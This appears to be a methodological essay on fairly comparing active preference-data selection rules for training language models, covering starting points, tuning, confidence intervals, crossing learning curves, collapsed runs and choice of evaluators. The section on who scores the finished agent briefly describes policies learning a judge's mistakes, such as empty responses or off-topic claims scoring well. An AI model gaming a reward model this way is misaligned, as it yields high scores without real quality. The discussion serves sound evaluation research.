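Published comparisons of exploration rules disagree partly because the experiments have different starting points. A starting point is everything researchers fix before the first query: the random seed, the reward model's initial weights, the starting policy and any comparison data the agent already has. Each of these can change which rule performs best.

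### Four parts of a starting point

The random seed controls chance events during a run, such as the order of the prompts, the responses the policy samples and the judge's random choices. The reward model's initial weights matter most in the first few batches, when they account for most of an ensemble's disagreement. The starting policy determines which responses can appear in the candidate pool, and earlier comparison data determine what the agent still has to learn.

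In the five-response example, a single earlier comparison is enough to put infomax ahead of random selection. With no earlier data, infomax compares C with D, which is worth nothing by itself, while a random pair is worth 0.07 on average. If the agent has already seen C beat D once, infomax compares C with E, which is worth 0.32, while a random pair is worth about 0.15.

Earlier data can also enter indirectly, through a reward model already trained on it. Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on such a model, which gave their active rules a head start that the ensembles of Dwaracherla and colleagues didn't have.

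Studies of active selection differ in which parts of the starting point they vary. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested a new active rule on three language models from different families. The table compares this experiment with four others.

| Study | Random seeds | Starting policies | Earlier preference data | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 5 | 1 | None | 1 |
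| Asghari and colleagues | Not stated | 1 | None | 1 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 5, for two of nine rules | 1 | In the ensemble's features | 1 |
| Oh and colleagues | 3 | 4 | Preferred responses, used for fine-tuning | 6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Not given with the main results | 3 | None for the selection rule | 1 per task |

None of the five deliberately varied the amount of earlier comparison data. Most developers already have some, so results from experiments that start with none may not apply to them.

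### Does data that suits one model suit another?

Lin and colleagues designed their rule, also called ActiveDPO, on the assumption that different models need different data. For each response, the rule computes the gradient of DPO's implicit reward, which shows how small changes to the model's weights would change that reward. It then picks the pair whose gradients differ in a direction that the pairs labelled so far cover least. The gradients come from the model being trained, so two models can select different pairs from the same pool.

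One test of the assumption used two models, made by fine-tuning Gemma-2B on two separate parts of a dataset grouped by meaning. The preference data was divided into three parts in the same way, and both models were trained on each part with DPO. One of the three parts gave one model its highest win rate and the other model its lowest.

This is weak evidence that the starting policy affects which data help. If the rankings were pure chance, Model 2's best dataset would be Model 1's worst a third of the time. Lin and colleagues call the differences marked but don't report how much the results varied across repeated runs. The three datasets also differed in topic and were not chosen by a selection rule. The test therefore shows that a model may need data on topics missing from its fine-tuning, which is a broader point than whether pairs selected for one model suit another.

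A more direct test would collect one dataset with each model and train both models on both datasets. Suppose the win rates are as follows:

| | Data collected with Model 1 | Data collected with Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Model 2 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The first model gains 0.03 from using its own data and the second gains 0.02, for an average of 0.025. This average isn't affected if one model is better overall or if one dataset is better for both. If the average were close to zero across several pairs of models, developers could safely reuse actively selected data.

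The main experiment gives further reason to test more than one model, because how well one rule performed depended on the model. In each round, every rule could choose 50 of 3,000 pairs, formed from three responses to each of 1,000 prompts. APL, which Oh and colleagues later compared with random selection, did well with Gemma-2B but worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B.

With Llama-2, APL did well in the first round and badly in later ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that the policy's confident rankings are often wrong at first, which makes checking them useful, but mostly right later. This explanation fits the weak DPO updates on confident pairs, but it can't explain a lead after the first 50 labels, because APL chose those pairs before DPO implied any differences in reward. A lead that early must come from APL's choice of prompts or from chance.

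### A protocol

The following steps would let researchers attribute a difference in results to the selection rule:

1. Before the first run, fix the final query budget, the win rates at which to compare query counts, the opponents and the evaluators.
2. Draw a set of starting points and run every rule from each of them.
3. Give every rule the same prompts in the same order, the same number of candidates, the same judge and the same training method.
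4. Give every rule the same number of tuning trials, using starting points and prompts that play no part in the final comparison.
5. Include random selection and a greedy rule as controls.
6. Test the agent at query counts that double each time, and plot the whole learning curve on a logarithmic query axis.
7. Report where the curves cross and how many queries each rule needs to reach each of the chosen win rates.
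8. Report the difference between the rules at the final budget for every starting point, with an interval for the average.

Step 3 is easy to break by accident. Lin and colleagues say that only the selection rule differed between their methods, but their version of APO, an earlier active rule, kept choosing among responses that the starting policy had generated, while the other rules received new responses each round. APO's poor results could therefore come from the old responses rather than from its selection rule.

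Differences in the reward model, like those between the two online arms in Asghari and colleagues' study, raise the same problem. They report that a larger network did not improve the other arms, which makes network size a less likely reason for the exploring arm's lead, but they don't show the corresponding learning curves.

In a simulation, researchers can also use the same random numbers to simulate the judge under every rule. They draw one number between 0 and 1 for each prompt in advance, and the judge picks the first response if the number is below its probability of preferring that response. Two rules that send the same pair for a prompt in the same order then get the same answer, so random variation in the labels can't favour one of them.

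#### Equal tuning

A rule with more settings gives researchers more chances to find a lucky result. If 12 settings are equally good, the best score among them will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean by chance alone. Trying 36 settings raises this to 2.1. A comparison is therefore most unfair when researchers tuned one rule and didn't tune the other at all.

Melikidze and colleagues gave each of their ensemble-based rules the same number of trials. They measured a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds on the language benchmarks, so picking the best of 12 equally good settings would add about 0.010 by luck. For each of their two new rules, that is more than half of the drop from the headline gain to the five-seed average. Rerunning the winning setting from new starting points and reporting only the reruns would avoid this selection bias.

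Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned the regularisation, learning rate and number of training steps for their agents. The ensemble agents also had a setting that controlled how much their members differed, and Boltzmann exploration was tried at eight temperatures. Passive sampling had neither setting, but it also had no selection rule to tune.

Tuning also uses labels that a data-efficiency ratio usually leaves out. Each new setting of an active rule changes the pairs it selects, so a developer who relies on human judges has to pay for new comparisons. Choosing when to stop training can also be expensive. In the offline arm, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 tuning prompts. For 200,000 choices, comparing the roughly 20 saved versions takes about 20,000 judgments, as many as the exploring agent needed for its whole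 training run. The judgments cost almost nothing in a simulation, and the researchers properly measured the final win rate on a different 1,000 prompts.

#### Two controls

Comparing an active rule with random selection from the same pool shows whether the rule helps at all. Comparing it with a greedy rule, which uses the reward model's scores but not its uncertainty estimates, shows whether those estimates help. If the active rule beats only random selection, its advantage may come entirely from the scores.

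The greedy control should target the same kind of pair as the rule under test. For double Thompson sampling, it would compare the two highest-scoring responses. For a rule that favors large quality gaps, it would compare the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Dwaracherla and colleagues' temperature sweep for Boltzmann exploration included both kinds of control.

### How the stopping point decides the winner

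Suppose rule X learns quickly at first and rule Y improves faster later. Each time the number of queries doubles, X gains 2 percentage points and Y gains 3.

| Queries | Win rate, X | Win rate, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 16,000 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 32,000 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 64,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

When the performance curves of two exploration rules cross, the better rule depends on the query budget. Rule X could be ahead of rule Y at 2,000 queries, level with it at 8,000, and behind it at 32,000, so studies that stopped at these points would reach different conclusions, each correct for its own budget. Infomax and double Thompson sampling crossed in this way in the 2024 experiment, and a much shorter experiment would have made infomax look excellent.

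The data-efficiency ratio computed from the same curves can depend on the chosen win rate. Rule X needs 1,000 queries to reach a win rate of 0.60 and rule Y needs 2,000, so X is twice as efficient at that level. To reach 0.72, X needs 64,000 queries and Y needs 32,000, so Y is twice as efficient. A single ratio is incomplete without its win rate, and ratios at several win rates show whether the advantage is growing or shrinking.

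#### Why use a logarithmic axis?

Asghari and colleagues argue that a linear query axis hides important differences between learning curves. In the example, a linear axis up to 64,000 queries would squeeze everything before the crossing into the first eighth of the plot. A logarithmic axis from 1,000 to 64,000 puts the crossing in the middle.

A logarithmic axis also makes data-efficiency ratios visible, because moving a fixed distance to the right always multiplies the number of queries by the same factor. The ratio between two curves is constant if the horizontal gap between them stays the same, and it grows if the gap widens.

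Another helpful plot, used by Dwaracherla and colleagues, shows how many queries double Thompson sampling needed to reach each win rate (horizontal axis) and how many an alternative needed (vertical axis). A constant ratio gives a straight line through the origin, and a growing advantage for double Thompson sampling bends the line upwards. They conclude that the advantage grows, but they describe their curves as concave, which would mean a shrinking advantage on these axes. Their description must either swap the axes or say "concave" where it should say "convex".

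#### How precisely can a crossing be located?

Small errors in the win rates can move a crossing a long way. Near 8,000 queries, the gap between X and Y changes by only 1 percentage point each time the number of queries doubles, so a 2-point error would move the crossing by two doublings, to 2,000 or 32,000 queries. Researchers should therefore locate the crossing separately for each starting point and report the range.

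Ratios of query counts are also sensitive to small errors in win rate. If doubling the queries raises X's win rate by 2 points, measuring that win rate 1 point too low makes X seem to need about 1.4 times as many queries as it does. The effect is larger where a curve is flatter. The thousandfold gain projected in the 2026 study is sensitive to the same kind of error.

Fixing the final budget in advance prevents researchers from stopping when their preferred rule happens to be ahead. They can still publish results from a longer run, as long as they also report the result at the planned budget.

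### How certain is a difference between two rules?

Suppose researchers run two rules from the same five starting points. At the final budget, the first rule's win rate minus the second's is 0.03, 0.01, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.00. The average difference is 0.01, and the standard deviation of the five differences is 0.016. The 95% confidence interval is

0.01 ± 2.78 × 0.016 / √5 = 0.01 ± 0.02

or from about −0.01 to 0.03. The number 2.78 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from only five values. The first rule could be up to 3 points better or 1 point worse.

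Now suppose the researchers ignore the pairing and treat the results as ten unrelated runs. If each rule's win rate has a standard deviation of 0.05 across starting points, the interval becomes

0.01 ± 2.31 × 0.05 × √(2/5) = 0.01 ± 0.07

Pairing makes the interval much narrower because a good starting point helps both rules, and subtracting one rule's result from the other's removes this shared effect. A paired study would need about 13 starting points to narrow the interval to ±0.01, while an unpaired study would need nearly 200 runs of each rule.

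#### When does pairing help?

Pairing helps only when the two rules tend to do well from the same starting points. Given the numbers above, the correlation between their win rates is 0.95. With no correlation, the paired interval would be about ±0.09, slightly wider than the unpaired one.

Sharing a random seed may not produce much correlation between runs. Melikidze and colleagues trained a model with DPO on the same data, and the average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.003 across five runs with different seeds and 0.004 across five runs with the same seed. Processors that work in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences grow during training. Two selection rules also send different pairs to the judge after the first few batches, so the same seed soon stops producing the same events.

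The seed mattered more for reward models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.011 across seeds and 0.004 with the same seed. On the part of the benchmark that tests equally good answers, the figures were 0.072 and 0.008. Pairing may therefore be more useful when the reward models share initial weights. The starting policy and earlier comparison data probably matter even more, because their effects last well beyond the first batches.

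#### What can three or five runs show?

The t interval assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, but a sign-flip test does not. If two rules are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so five differences have 32 equally likely patterns of signs. Even the most one-sided result, in which one rule wins from all five starting points, then has a probability of 2/32, or 6%. The probability of a clean sweep is 3% with six starting points and 25% with three.

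Another common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws five values with replacement from the five observed differences and records how much their average varies. With so few values, the resulting interval is too narrow. For the differences above, it is about ±0.012 instead of ±0.020.

An interval also covers only the kind of variation that the researchers sampled. Melikidze and colleagues tested the whole selection process with five seeds but kept the candidate responses and the judge's scores the same, so their standard deviation of 0.006 leaves out the variation that new responses would add.

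For the same reason, extra seeds can't replace extra starting policies. Suppose a rule's average advantage, measured precisely with many seeds, is 0.03 with one policy, 0.01 with another and −0.01 with a third. The average across policies is again 0.01, but an interval meant to cover other policies has to treat these as three observations, so it runs from −0.04 to 0.06.

#### Why more prompts do not replace more starting points

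Testing a finished agent on more prompts measures that agent more precisely, but it provides no information about what would have happened from another starting point. For one rule's average win rate,

variance of the average = (variance between starting points) / S + (variance between prompts) / P

where S is the number of starting points and P is the number of test prompts, the same ones for every run.

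The second term depends on how researchers record the judge's preferences. The reliability of Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated judge gives a rough estimate of how much averaging preference probabilities helps. If the judge prefers a response with probability p, two answers to the same query differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Repeated answers agreed 62% of the time on average and differed 38% of the time, so the average of p(1 − p) was 0.19. When the win rate is 0.5, single choices have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.19 comes from the judge's randomness and 0.06 from variation in p between prompts.

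Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of its single choices removes the larger part of the variance. If the test responses are about as hard to judge as the repeated queries, this lowers the standard error with 2,048 prompts from 1.1 percentage points to about 0.5. Single choices would need about four times as many prompts to reach the same precision. Human judges only provide choices, so a study with people needs more prompts or several raters per prompt.

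The average win rate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points with averaged probabilities, 2,048 prompts, five starting points and a standard deviation of 0.05 between starting points. Unlimited prompts would reduce the error only to 2.2 points, whereas 20 starting points with the same 2,048 prompts would reduce it to 1.2.

### Runs that collapse

A rule can have a lower average because it is usually worse or because it occasionally fails. In the study by Oh and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B had a win rate of 0.737 ± 0.387 under random selection and 0.965 ± 0.003 under APL when it learned harmlessness from the DeBERTa judge. Two runs at 0.96 and one at 0.29 would give exactly the figures for random selection. If those were the runs, the two rules did about equally well in a typical run, and one failure caused almost all of the 23-point gap.

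Researchers should list every run, state how many collapsed, and give the median or the average of the surviving runs alongside the average of all runs. Leaving out the collapsed runs would favour the less stable rule. Researchers also need to define collapse before they see the results, for example as a large loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks or a large share of empty responses.

A small study can easily miss an occasional collapse. If a rule fails in 20% of runs, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time, and five will all succeed 33% of the time. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

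Collapses also affect data efficiency. If a third of runs fail and each new attempt needs new labels, a developer needs labels for 1.5 runs on average to get one good agent. This would cancel a 1.5-fold advantage in data efficiency. Going back to an earlier version of the policy can save some of the labels, but researchers must then allow it for every rule.

### Which opponent should the agents face?

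Suppose two agents both end with a reward of 2, but one started at 0 and the other at 1. The first beats its starting policy 88% of the time, and the second beats its own 73% of the time. The finished agents are equally good, and the first wins more often only because its opponent is weaker. A study that uses several starting policies should therefore test every agent against the same opponent.

The common opponent shouldn't be too weak, because a weak opponent makes differences in reward harder to detect. Agents with rewards of 2 and 2.5 beat an opponent with a reward of 0 in 88% and 92% of comparisons, a gap of 4 percentage points. Against an opponent with a reward of 2, they win 50% and 62%, a gap of 12 points.

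Even when all agents face the same opponent, the choice of opponent can affect their ranking if they are good at different prompts. For example, one agent might have a reward of 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the others, while another has 1.4 on all of them.

| Opponent's reward | Uneven agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 80% |
| 2 | 43% | 35% |

The steady agent does better against the weak opponent, and the uneven agent does better against the strong one. The Bradley–Terry model holds on every prompt, but a win counts once however large the lead, so the uneven agent's best answers earn little credit against the weak opponent. Testing against two opponents of different strength would reveal this, as would comparing the finished agents directly with each other.

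### Who should score the finished agent?

The judge that supplied the training labels should not be the only evaluator, because an agent can learn that judge's mistakes. Besides the policy that learned to return empty responses, Oh and colleagues found one, trained with the DeBERTa judge, that made a claim about an election when asked what naphthalene does.

Lin and colleagues used one reward model per task both to label the pairs and to score the finished agents on 100 prompts. Their results show which rule raised that model's scores the most. If ActiveDPO finds the reward model's weaknesses faster than other rules, its agents would score higher without writing better responses.

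A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a judge is safe to optimise against. Melikidze and colleagues considered a Skywork reward model that scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the judge they finally used, but labelling training data with it in early experiments produced much worse language models. A second judge is most useful if it comes from a different model family and was trained on different data, because it is then less likely to share the first judge's errors. A small sample of human comparisons can check both judges.

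Comparing evaluators may also reveal a real trade-off. In the study by Oh and colleagues, with GPT-5-mini as the judge on the harmlessness task, random selection had a higher win rate than APL for all three models. APL had the better change in benchmark accuracy for all three, by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Combining the two measures into a single score would require deciding how much accuracy a percentage point of win rate is worth. Developers may reasonably disagree about that, and reporting both measures lets them decide for themselves.

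Capability checks can miss failures too. The seven benchmarks in that study are multiple-choice tests, which usually measure the probability a model assigns to each listed answer. A model that writes empty responses to ordinary prompts could still do well on them. Researchers should therefore include at least one check of text the agent generates freely, and record how often its responses are empty or irrelevant.

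Response length needs a separate check because it can bias both judges and selection rules. Lin and colleagues rescale their gradients to equal size so that length doesn't influence which pairs the rule selects, but they say in one place that the unscaled rule would favour shorter responses and in another that it would favour longer ones. Reporting the average length of the selected responses, with and without rescaling, would show which is true. Researchers can also compare the finished agents' win rates on pairs of responses of similar length. If one rule's advantage disappears on these pairs, its agent may have learned mainly to write more.
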